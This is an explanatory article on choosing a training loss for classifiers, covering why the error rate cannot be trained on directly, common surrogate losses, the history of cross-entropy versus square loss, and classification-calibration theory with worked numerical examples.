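# Choosing the training loss for a classifier: what theory and experiments say

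## What is a training loss, and why is the error rate not used as one?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples. During training, an algorithm runs the classifier on an example, computes a number called the training loss that measures how badly the output fits the correct label, and adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce that number. The developer must choose a formula for the loss before training begins. For neural networks, it is nearly always cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.

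Most users want a classifier that is seldom wrong and do not care about cross-entropy as such. The choice of training loss matters only because training directly on the error rate fails.

### Scores, predictions and the lowest possible error

For each input, a classifier with K classes produces K raw numbers, s₁ to s_K. These are its scores, or logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Where probabilities are wanted too, the softmax function converts the scores:

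p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The exponentials make every value positive and the division makes them sum to one. A higher score always gives a higher probability, so softmax never changes the predicted class. With two classes, labeled +1 and −1 by convention, a single score f(x) is enough. The classifier predicts +1 when f(x) is positive and −1 when it is negative.

The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the distribution the data come from. That distribution is unknown, so training uses the average loss over the training examples. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the risk under this loss is the error rate.

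Some errors are unavoidable. Suppose that 70% of all emails with a certain wording are spam. A classifier that sees only the wording must give them all the same answer, and the better answer, "spam", is still wrong 30% of the time. Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, applies this reasoning to each input to derive the best possible rule, which is to pick the most probable class given the input. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes risk for the zero-one loss. (Every other loss also has a Bayes risk, the lowest risk that any function can reach under that loss.) With two classes, let η(x) be the probability that input x belongs to class +1. The lowest possible error rate is then the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over the inputs (Frank, 2025, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*). If η is 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.6 for the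 other half, the lowest possible error rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. A classifier with an error rate of 28% then has an excess error of 3 percentage points, and no choice of loss can remove the other 25.

### Why training on the error rate fails

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

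If a classifier gets 280 of its 1,000 training examples wrong, changing one parameter by a millionth shifts its scores slightly, but the number of errors stays at 280 unless two scores for some example were almost equal. As the parameters vary, the training error rate therefore stays flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps. Frank notes that its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent would leave the parameters unchanged, however good or bad the classifier is.

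For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input's features, methods other than gradient descent can find weights that make no training errors, provided such weights exist. The perceptron algorithm, which Rosenblatt developed in 1957, corrects its weights after each example that it gets wrong or only narrowly right. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), it needs at most (2 + D²)/γ² corrections, where D is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance from the best separating boundary to the nearest example.

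When no linear rule is perfect, as is usual with real data, minimising the zero-one loss is NP-hard. No known method does it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Settling for an approximate answer does not help much. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) considers data in which an "and" of some of the input bits fits 99% of the examples. Such a rule is itself a linear classifier, yet the paper proves that it is still NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51% of the examples. Always giving the more common answer is already right on at least half.

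These are worst-case results, and they are narrower than their usual summary suggests. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), the NP-hardness proofs apply only to algorithms that must return a linear classifier. For algorithms that may return any function, the arguments for hardness need further assumptions, some of them from cryptography. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, say people train on cross-entropy instead of the zero-one loss because of computational hardness, but for neural networks the flatness of the zero-one loss seems more important. Minimising cross-entropy over the parameters of a deep network is also difficult, and Loog observes that with neural networks one can rarely expect to find the global optimum, but cross-entropy does provide a gradient that training can follow.

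### The standard surrogates

The solution is to minimise a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to optimise than the error rate and tends to be low when errors are few. With two classes, the common surrogates depend only on the margin m = y·f(x), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the score. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the score is far from zero on the correct side.

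| Loss | Formula | m = −2 (wrong) | m = 0.5 (just right) | m = 3 (clearly right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if m < 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Square | (1 − m)² | 9 | 0.25 | 4 |

Logistic regression minimises the logistic loss, and the support vector machine minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, minimises the exponential loss. All five surrogates are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below the curve. With a linear classifier, a convex loss gives a training problem in which every local minimum is also a global minimum.

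The columns for m = −2 and m = 3 show where the formulas part ways. A badly misclassified example costs 2 or 3 under the logistic and hinge losses but 7 to 9 under the others, so a single wrong label in the training data pulls harder on a classifier that minimises one of those. Once the margin passes 1, the hinge loss is zero and the example stops influencing training, while the logistic loss keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. The square loss behaves oddly here. It is 4 for a clearly correct prediction, because the score has overshot its target of 1. The squared hinge removes that penalty. (Its names vary: Loog lists it as the truncated squared loss, and a table in Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, has it as "quadratic".)

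Both of them also take the logarithm in the logistic loss to base 2, so that all five curves lie on or above the zero-one loss. This multiplies the logistic loss by a constant and does not move its minimum. The average surrogate loss is then an upper bound on the error rate. For example, if the average hinge loss on the training set is 0.08, at most 8% of the training examples are misclassified. The bound is of limited use, because an average above 1 does not rule out any error rate, and the function with the lowest surrogate loss need not be the one with the fewest errors. Surrogates whose minimiser always picks the most probable class are called classification-calibrated. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, theory can sometimes relate a surrogate to the zero-one loss, but practitioners generally choose these losses heuristically and find out by trial and error how well they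 work.

With more than two classes, the margin becomes the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Crammer and Singer's multiclass hinge loss applies the hinge formula to that margin, while Weston and Watkins's version sums a hinge term for each of the other classes. Cross-entropy also depends on every class's score, because −log p_y = log Σ_j exp(s_j − s_y), where y is the true class, s_j is the score of class j, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, the terms of the sum are 1 and e^(−m), which gives the logistic loss in the table.

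Two further losses compare the classifier's output with the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The Brier loss is the squared distance from this list to the predicted probabilities, and the square loss is the squared distance from it to the raw scores, with no softmax applied. Researchers mix up the two names. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, describe the square loss as "also known as the Brier score", but they trained on raw scores, having removed the softmax layer because it appeared to impede optimisation. They also divide the loss by the number of classes, which the definition here does not.

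### One prediction under five losses

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores (2, 1, 0), and the second class is the true one. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier wrongly predicts the first class. Cross-entropy is −log 0.245 = 1.41. The Brier loss is 0.665² + (0.245 − 1)² + 0.090² = 1.02. The true class's score is 1 below the highest other score, so the margin is −1 and the Crammer–Singer hinge loss is 2. The square loss is 2² + 0² + 0² = 4, or 4/3 in Hui and Belkin's version. All of the square loss comes from the first class, because the scores of the other two equal their targets.

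In one of the last two columns of the table, the second score rises to 2.1, just enough to correct the prediction. In the other, all three scores rise by 10.

| Loss | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 2.1, 0) | (12, 11, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Brier | 1.02 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Crammer–Singer hinge | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Square | 4 | 5.21 | 344 |

Correcting the prediction lowers every loss except the square loss, which rises because the score of 2.1 overshoots the target of 1. Raising all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them, so the probabilities and the margin stay the same and only the square loss changes. Training on the square loss pushes scores towards particular values, while the other surrogates depend only on the differences between scores.

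The example also shows that a surrogate can provide a nonzero gradient where the zero-one loss cannot. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, here (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). A gradient descent step therefore lowers the first score, raises the second and lowers the third slightly. The gradient of the zero-one loss at the same point is (0, 0, 0), so a step would leave the scores unchanged.

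### The training loss and the test

The measure used to test a classifier need not be the loss used to train it. The engineer uses the training loss to set the classifier's parameters, then applies the test measure to examples held back from training. Zhong calls the test measure the target loss when it takes the form of a loss. It is often the error rate, which is usable at this stage because counting mistakes needs no gradient. The training loss and the test measure can be very different. In their speech experiments, Hui and Belkin used the loss to train only the acoustic model, a classifier that in one case had 1,000 classes. A separate language model and decoder then turned its output into text, and the test measure was the share of words or characters that were wrong.

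Any comparison between losses has to use a shared test measure of this sort. The values 1.41 and 4 in the example describe the same prediction, so they don't show that cross-entropy did better.

The right measure depends on what the classifier is for. Usually we want few errors, and the zero-one loss measures exactly that. But it treats all mistakes as equally bad, and Loog gives the example of a rotten-fruit detector, where throwing away a fresh apple may cost less than letting a bad one through. Suppose letting a rotten apple through costs ten times as much as discarding a fresh one. If p is the probability that an apple is rotten, keeping it has an expected cost of 10p and discarding it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the grower should discard it whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. This decision requires accurate probabilities, so a detector that reports only its best guess, or one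 that reports 9% when the true probability might be 30%, is not enough. A loss is called proper if its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. How much weight to give accurate probabilities is open to argument, and Hui and Belkin hold that accurate classification takes precedence in many practical settings.

A third demand on a training loss is that it produce reusable features. Features are the numerical descriptions of the input computed by the layers before the scores, and engineers often reuse them for tasks that the original labels didn't cover. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the losses and training penalties they tried gave higher accuracy on ImageNet than plain cross-entropy, but the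 features from those networks did substantially worse when frozen and applied to other tasks. The best loss for the original classes can therefore be the wrong choice for someone who plans to reuse the features unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss made little difference when they retrained the whole network on the new task.

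## Why is cross-entropy the default?

The goal of making few errors does not by itself favour cross-entropy over other losses. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe softmax cross-entropy as a replacement for the error rate that is "pluck[ed] out of thin air" in the hope that it will work well in evaluation. Any of the surrogates in the previous section could fill the same role. In the 1980s, most neural networks learned by minimising another of them, the squared difference between their outputs and the correct answers.

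*Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks* (Baum and Wilczek, 1988) was an early proposal to replace squared error. Its main example was medical diagnosis, with symptoms as inputs and illnesses as outputs. Baum and Wilczek proposed treating each output as the probability of an illness and choosing the weights that made the recorded diagnoses most likely. They called squared error "ad-hoc" and thought that training on the likelihood would "very likely" be more efficient, but they ran no experiment. The case for cross-entropy still rests largely on the claims that it has a sound statistical meaning and trains faster.

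### Maximum likelihood

Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the correct labels of three emails. If the emails are independent, the probability it assigns to all three labels is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43. This product is the likelihood of the labels, and maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that maximise it. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign and dividing by three gives 0.28, the average cross-entropy. The parameters that minimise cross-entropy are therefore the same ones that maximise the likelihood.

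The argument has a second form. Let q be the true distribution of classes at some input and p the classifier's prediction. The expected cross-entropy there is

−Σ_k q_k log p_k = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where H(q) is the entropy of q, which the classifier cannot change, and KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If 70% of emails with some wording are spam, predicting 70% costs 0.61 on average and predicting 90% costs 0.76. The difference of 0.15 is the divergence. Training labels are usually one-hot, and a one-hot label has zero entropy, so on the training set cross-entropy and the divergence are the same number.

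Maximum likelihood has a strong classical guarantee when some setting of the parameters reproduces the true probabilities. Under standard conditions, the estimate then converges to those probabilities as the data grow, and in large samples no other well-behaved estimator is more precise. If no setting reproduces them, the estimate converges to the member of the model family with the smallest average divergence from the true probabilities, which may not be the member that makes the fewest errors. Suppose the family contains only two classifiers, and we test them on ten examples of a two-class problem. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on nine examples and 0.00001 on the tenth. The second gives it 0.6 on eight and 0.4 on two. The first makes one error and the second makes two, but their average cross-entropies are 1.25 and 0.59, so maximum likelihood chooses the second.

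When Bridle presented *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* at a conference in 1989, speech recognisers modelled the sounds of each word and fitted each model by maximum likelihood. Bridle warned that this could classify poorly when the assumed form of the distributions was wrong, as it usually was. On a ten-class speech problem, such a classifier got 68% of unseen examples right. Training the same model to maximise the probability of the correct label, which amounts to minimising cross-entropy, raised this to 78%. Both methods are maximum likelihood, but the first maximises the likelihood of the sounds given the word, and the second that of the word given the sounds, which is closer to the task. The maximum likelihood principle alone therefore did not settle which loss to use.

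A large neural network has the opposite problem, since it can often fit every training label. Once the true class has the highest score on every example, multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 raises the likelihood further. Belkin (2021) stresses in *Fit without fear* that the loss reaches zero only at infinity. The likelihood then has no maximum at any finite setting of the parameters, and the resulting classifier depends on the training algorithm and on when it stops. The predicted probabilities can also be wrong. If the network can tell the training emails apart by some irrelevant detail, it can lower its loss by giving each email's label a probability near 1, even where only 70% of similar emails are spam. For such reasons, Hui and Belkin doubt that we can learn much about modern networks from the classical analysis of logistic regression.

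Some teachers use the same statistical reasoning against squared error. In the course slides *Cross-entropy loss*, Fleuret calls squared error "conceptually wrong for classification" because it assumes Gaussian noise around a target in a space where distances mean something, and "dog" is no closer to "school bus" than to "building". This objection is weaker than it sounds, because one-hot labels are all equally far apart. Bridle also notes the well-known fact that the output that minimises the expected squared error is the expected value of the target, which for a one-hot label is the probability of the class. A model flexible enough to reach that minimum would therefore learn the right probabilities from squared error without any Gaussian noise.

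### The gradient

The other argument is about the speed of learning. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score and p the probability of the first class. Let y be 1 if the example belongs to that class and 0 if not. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 0 or 1. The gradient of the squared error (p − y)² with respect to the score contains this slope as a factor:

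2(p − y) · p(1 − p)

Cross-entropy is steeper in p. Its derivative is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and multiplying by the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), cancels the denominator and leaves p − y. The table gives the size of each gradient for an example of the first class (y = 1). The last column is for the square loss on the raw score, with a target of 1.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Squared error through a sigmoid | Square loss on the raw score |
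|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 11.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 15.8 |

When a network has a sigmoid output, squared error corrects the worst mistakes the least, so a network that starts out confidently wrong about an example may take a very long time to change its prediction.

Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, compared cross-entropy with squared error. They trained networks to tell whether a string of ten bits contained two or three separate blocks of 1s, using 100 of the 792 such strings. When each hidden unit was connected to six neighbouring bits, training took about 2,150 passes through the training set with squared error and 189 with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy did not improve accuracy on strings outside the training set. With six bits per hidden unit, both losses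 gave 68% accuracy, and with four bits, cross-entropy gave 81% and squared error 90%. Solla and colleagues concluded that the advantage was in learning time, and left open whether cross-entropy was generally preferable.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that softmax with cross-entropy "worked much better" for classification than the traditional quadratic cost. They attributed this to fewer plateaus, regions where the loss is almost flat. To illustrate, they plotted both losses against two weights of a small network with random inputs and targets.

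The small gradient in this argument comes from the sigmoid. If the square loss is applied to the raw scores, as in the last column of the table, the gradient grows with the size of the mistake. Janocha and Czarnecki (2017), in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification*, prove that squared error on sigmoid or softmax outputs has a vanishing gradient for badly misclassified examples and is not convex in the last layer's weights. Squared error on raw scores has neither defect. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the square loss on raw scores was among the fastest to train in networks with at least two hidden layers, while the version on probabilities was much slower. They used one learning rate for every loss, which may have affected the exact ranking, but the difference between the two versions is what we would expect from their gradients. The gradient argument is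 therefore a good reason to prefer cross-entropy to the Brier loss, but not to the square loss on raw scores.

As the previous section showed, the square loss also penalises correct predictions whose scores overshoot their targets. In Fleuret's three-class example, where the first class is correct, the scores (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, 1) have the same square loss, although only (2, −1, −1) gives the right prediction. Cross-entropy is about 0.09 for the first and 1.86 for the second. If the model is flexible enough, training will move the first set of scores towards the label without harming accuracy, but training a less flexible model to avoid overshooting may reduce its accuracy.

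The square loss is also harder to use with many classes. Hui and Belkin average it over the classes, so with 1,000 classes and all scores at zero, the gradient for the true class's score has magnitude 0.002, compared with 0.999 for cross-entropy. On ImageNet they raised the true class's target from 1 to 30 and multiplied its term by 15. This increases the gradient to 2 × 15 × 30/1,000 = 0.9, close to what cross-entropy gives without adjustment.

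### How the field switched

With more than two classes, separate sigmoid outputs need not add up to one. Bridle's 1989 paper recommended an exponential formula whose outputs always do, and named it "softmax". Bridle called softmax and cross-entropy "natural partners" because the gradient of cross-entropy through softmax is simple.

The move from the quadratic cost to cross-entropy with softmax seems to have been gradual. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and leCun report that they "discovered numerous difficulties" when they tried building softmax into the training of a network that read handwritten digits at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They called softmax highly useful, but preferred to train without it and convert the outputs to probabilities afterwards, using a separate set of examples. Glorot and Bengio still described the quadratic cost as traditional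 in 2010. By 2017, according to Janocha and Czarnecki, the "vast majority" of papers and applications used cross-entropy.

Meanwhile, the hinge loss had held a similar position. When support vector machines, which use it, were the leading classifiers, most researchers believed it was clearly better for classification than the square loss. Rifkin tested this belief in *Everything old is new again*, a 2002 doctoral thesis. He compared support vector machines with regularised least squares, which uses the same kind of model and the same penalty on complexity but replaces the hinge loss with the square loss. The two performed essentially equally well on both artificial and real problems. He also noted that the same theoretical bounds on the error for new data applied to both. He advised choosing between them by how much computation each method needs. Least squares requires solving only one system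 of linear equations, whereas a support vector machine needs a specialised solver but produces a classifier that depends on only some of the training examples.

Both Belkin's survey and his paper with Hui present this as a parallel to today's reliance on cross-entropy. The earlier case shows that a whole field can be confident about a loss without good evidence, but it doesn't show whether cross-entropy is better than the square loss in a deep network. The methods Rifkin compared have convex training problems, so training reliably finds the best solution for each loss, and the shape of the gradient along the way hardly matters. It may matter a great deal in deep networks. Janocha and Czarnecki found that the ranking of losses on a linear model changed as soon as they added hidden layers.

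### How the default sustains itself

Students are likely to learn cross-entropy first and may learn no other loss. Hui and Belkin observed in 2020 that it was the only loss that two popular textbooks, *Deep Learning* and *Dive into Deep Learning*, specifically discussed for training neural classifiers. Lecture notes from FAU, a university in Germany, use the gradient argument to present cross-entropy as a fix for the "learning slowdown" caused by squared error through a sigmoid. A student who learns only this comparison will think that squared error is slow, and may never learn that removing the sigmoid also solves the problem.

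Software defaults reinforce the habit of using cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin list it as the default for classification in Hugging Face Transformers, ESPnet and torchvision, widely used packages for language, speech and images. But changing the loss takes only a line or two of code in PyTorch, the library that Fleuret teaches. PyTorch includes squared error and a multiclass hinge loss, and its cross-entropy function takes raw scores, so the network has no softmax layer to remove.

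Finding the settings that go with a loss takes longer. When researchers design a network, they try many architectures, learning rates and training schedules and keep what works best, nearly always under cross-entropy. Anyone who then switches to another loss is testing it on a network selected for how well it worked with cross-entropy. Janocha and Czarnecki deliberately used a simple network for their colour-image experiments because they considered the best networks "heavily overfitted to the log loss". As early as 1988, Solla and colleagues had to halve the step size when they moved from squared error to cross-entropy, because the network oscillated at the old value.

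Hui and Belkin kept the published settings, except that they raised the learning rate for the square loss and rescaled the loss when there were 42 or more classes. Even so, the square loss matched or beat cross-entropy on most of their tasks. They conjecture that it would do even better, and need no rescaling, in networks designed for it. That is plausible, but testing it would require repeating years of architecture design with the square loss.

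### Complaints, and a defence

Several researchers have objected that cross-entropy is the default with little justification. Hui and Belkin say they know of "few empirical evaluations or compelling theoretical analyses" to support it, and Belkin adds that little theory backs the standard claim that cross-entropy is a better surrogate for the error rate than the square loss. Dräger and Dunkelau (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Loss Function Variation in Deep Learning for Classification*, see signs of a "dogmatic mindset". They quote papers that state their loss in a single sentence without giving a reason, and cite others, with hundreds or thousands of citations, that never mention which loss they used. One of their examples uses squared error, so the problem they describe is not limited to cross-entropy.

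They want researchers to tune the loss as they tune the learning rate, but their own experiments show how hard that is to do well. They recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence over cross-entropy, but the two are the same function with their one-hot labels, so the differences in accuracy must come from the tuning, chance or the code. Someone who adds the loss to a search can easily make the same mistake and credit a new loss with an improvement that came from a luckier learning rate.

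Developers also have practical reasons to keep cross-entropy. It is convex in the scores, has no parameters of its own to set, handles thousands of classes without rescaling, and has published settings for almost every architecture. Convexity is a weak reason to prefer it, since the hinge and square losses are also convex. The published settings matter more, because a fair trial of another loss requires a new search for the learning rate, with a training run for each value and several more to average out the effect of random starting weights. Most of the gains that Hui and Belkin found were below one percentage point of accuracy. Checking for such a gain takes little time if a model trains in minutes, but if training takes weeks, a developer can reasonably keep cross-entropy without believing that it is the best loss available.

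## When does minimising a surrogate loss also minimise errors?

A surrogate loss is useful only if lowering it also lowers the error rate. In the previous section, maximising likelihood led to the worse of two classifiers, but those were the only two available. With a wider choice, the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy might also make the fewest errors. Whether minimising a loss also minimises errors in this way depends on the loss, and for two classes there is a complete theory of which losses have this property.

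*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) lists three reasons why a trained classifier may make more errors than necessary: the training set is too small, the model cannot represent the best function, or the surrogate loss has its minimum in the wrong place. To isolate the third, the paper assumes that the data distribution is fully known and that the model can be any function of the input.

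### One input at a time

With a free choice of function, the score at one input has no bearing on the score at another, so we can minimise the expected loss at each input separately. Consider an input that belongs to class +1 with probability η, and suppose the classifier gives it the score s. The margin is s if the label is +1 and −s if it is −1. Under a margin loss φ, the expected loss at this input is therefore

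C(s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s)

The conditional risk is the expected loss from giving a particular score to a particular input. Suppose that 70% of emails with a certain wording are spam, and that spam is class +1. The conditional risk is lowest at a score of 1 for the hinge loss (where the risk is 0.6), 0.85 for the logistic loss (0.61) and 0.4 for the square loss (0.84). All three scores are positive, so all three classifiers predict "spam", which is the prediction with the lowest error rate for these emails.

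H(η) is the lowest conditional risk over all scores, and H⁻(η) is the lowest when the score must be zero or have the wrong sign. In the spam example, the hinge loss has H = 0.6 and H⁻ = 1. Bartlett and colleagues call φ classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is greater than H(η) for every η other than 1/2, so that failing to pick the more likely class always raises the lowest achievable conditional risk. This definition compares two lowest values instead of checking the sign of the best score, so it also covers cases where no best score exists. For example, if all emails with a certain wording are spam, the logistic loss keeps falling as the score grows.

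A loss can be classification-calibrated without producing calibrated probabilities. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but its best score is 1 whether 60% or 99% of the emails are spam, so the score doesn't determine the probability.

Their main theorem extends this condition from single inputs to whole data distributions. If φ is classification-calibrated, then for every distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches the lowest possible also has an error rate that approaches the lowest possible. Without calibration, this fails for some distribution with a single input. Statisticians call a loss with this guarantee consistent.

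### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) is negative, so there is no need to check every value of η.

To see why a negative slope is enough, suppose that η is above 1/2 and differentiate the conditional risk at a score of zero:

C′(0) = η φ′(0) − (1 − η) φ′(0) = (2η − 1) φ′(0)

The slope of the risk at zero is negative, so a small positive score has a lower risk than a score of zero. No negative score does better than zero, because a convex curve never passes below its tangent, and the tangent at zero rises to the left. The lowest risk is therefore on the positive side, which is the correct side when η is above 1/2. If φ′(0) were zero or positive, the tangent would not fall to the right, so no positive score would do better than zero. When η is below 1/2, the same argument applies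 with positive and negative scores swapped.

All five surrogates in the first section's table meet this condition. Their slopes at a margin of zero are −1/2 for the logistic loss, −1 for the hinge and exponential losses, and −2 for the square and squared hinge losses. The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, but with two classes, minimising it still minimises errors.

A kink at zero is another matter. Bartlett and colleagues give this example:

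φ(m) = e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0, and e^(−m) for m > 0

The function is convex, decreasing and never below the zero-one loss, but minimising it doesn't always minimise errors. Its slope is −2 just to the left of zero and −1 just to the right. Suppose that 60% of a group of emails are spam, and raise their score from zero to a small positive number t. The loss on the spam falls by about t and the loss on the rest rises by about 2t, so the average changes by −0.6t + 0.8t = 0.2t. Lowering the score by t instead changes the average by 1.2t − 0.4t = 0.8t. Both changes increase the loss, so the best score is zero. By symmetry, it is also zero for a group that is 40% spam, and the same holds for every proportion of spam η from 1/3 to 2/3. A classifier that minimises this loss therefore gives both groups the same score, although an email from the first group is probably spam and one from the second probably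 isn't.

Removing the 1 from the hinge loss gives max(0, −m), which fails in a simpler way. This loss is zero whenever the score is zero, so a classifier that scores every input zero minimises it, whatever the labels.

The derivative test applies only to convex losses, but some non-convex losses are also classification-calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(m), which levels off at 2 for badly misclassified examples.

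### From excess surrogate risk to excess error

So far the theory covers only the limit in which the surrogate risk reaches its minimum. Training stops short of that, and a developer wants to know how many avoidable errors may remain. Bartlett and colleagues bound these errors with a function they call the ψ-transform.

At an input where 70% of the examples are spam, predicting "not spam" is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. The excess error there is 0.4, which is the gap between the two class probabilities. Call this gap θ, so that the likelier class has probability (1 + θ)/2. For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, the best score without the right sign is zero, which costs φ(0). A wrong prediction therefore adds at least

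ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

to the conditional risk. (For nonconvex losses, ψ is the largest convex function that lies on or below H⁻ − H.) The excess surrogate risk is the surrogate risk minus the lowest that any function can reach, and it obeys the bound

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk

The proof starts by writing the excess error as an average over inputs, where each input contributes θ if the classifier picks the less likely class there and zero otherwise. Where an input contributes θ, its excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(θ), and elsewhere it is at least zero. The average of ψ over the contributions is therefore at most the excess surrogate risk. Because ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that ψ of the excess error is at most that average, and so at most the excess surrogate risk.

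To use the bound, we need H for each loss. With the hinge loss, the best score is 1 in the direction of the likelier class. Only the less likely class then incurs a loss, which is 2, so H = 2 × (1 − θ)/2 = 1 − θ. Since φ(0) = 1, ψ(θ) = θ. With the square loss, the best score is θ (0.4 in the spam example), so H = 1 − θ² and ψ(θ) = θ². The squared hinge has the same ψ as the square loss. The exponential loss has H = √(1 − θ²). For the logistic loss, H is the entropy of the two class probabilities, and ψ is log 2 minus that entropy. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) gives the formula for this ψ shown in the table. When θ is small, ψ is about θ²/2 for both the exponential and logistic losses.

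| Loss | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error if the excess surrogate risk is 0.01 | Excess surrogate risk that guarantees an excess error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Square, squared hinge | θ² | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
| Logistic | ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] | 0.14 | 0.00005 |

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that no better bound holds for all distributions. For the square loss, a worst case occurs when every email has a 55% chance of being spam and a classifier gives each one a score just below zero. The classifier is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%, an excess error of 0.10. Its square loss averages about 1, and the lowest possible average is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so the excess surrogate risk is only about 0.01.

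Data like these are unusually noisy. If every email were either 90% or 10% likely to be spam, each prediction of the less likely class would add 0.8 to the excess error and at least 0.8² = 0.64 to the excess square loss. If the excess square loss were 0.01, the excess error would be at most 0.01 × 0.8/0.64 = 0.0125.

The ψ bound improves on the simpler bound in the first section, that the error rate is at most the average surrogate loss. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári show how loose that simpler bound can be. If 70% of emails are spam and the classifier has no other information, the lowest possible average hinge loss is 0.6. For a classifier that achieves this minimum, the simpler bound allows an error rate of up to 60%, although the actual rate is 30%. The ψ bound gives exactly 30%, because the excess hinge loss is zero.

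The bound holds in only one direction, so a classifier can have a low error rate and still have a high surrogate loss. For example, multiplying all the scores of the best possible classifier by ten leaves its error rate unchanged but can greatly increase its surrogate loss.

The hinge loss has the smallest bound in the table, but the bounds don't rank the losses, because the losses use different units. Measuring the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms multiplies it by 1.44 without changing its minimiser, yet the bound for an excess of 0.01 drops from 0.14 to 0.12. Multiplying the hinge loss by 100 would make its bound for the same excess 100 times smaller. An excess of 0.01 is also harder to reach for some losses than for others. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári warn that a curved ψ, such as θ², would mean slower learning only if the surrogate risks fell equally fast, which they may not. For example,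 if the excess hinge loss shrank in proportion to 1/√n with n training examples, and the excess square loss in proportion to 1/n, both bounds on the excess error would shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

### More than two classes

Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, and Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, extended the theory to any number of classes. The conditional risk becomes the sum, over the classes, of each class's probability times the loss if that class is the true one. A loss passes the test if the scores that minimise this sum give the highest score only to a most probable class. Tewari and Bartlett prove that, as with two classes, a loss is consistent exactly when it passes this test at every input. Several natural extensions of the hinge loss fail it.

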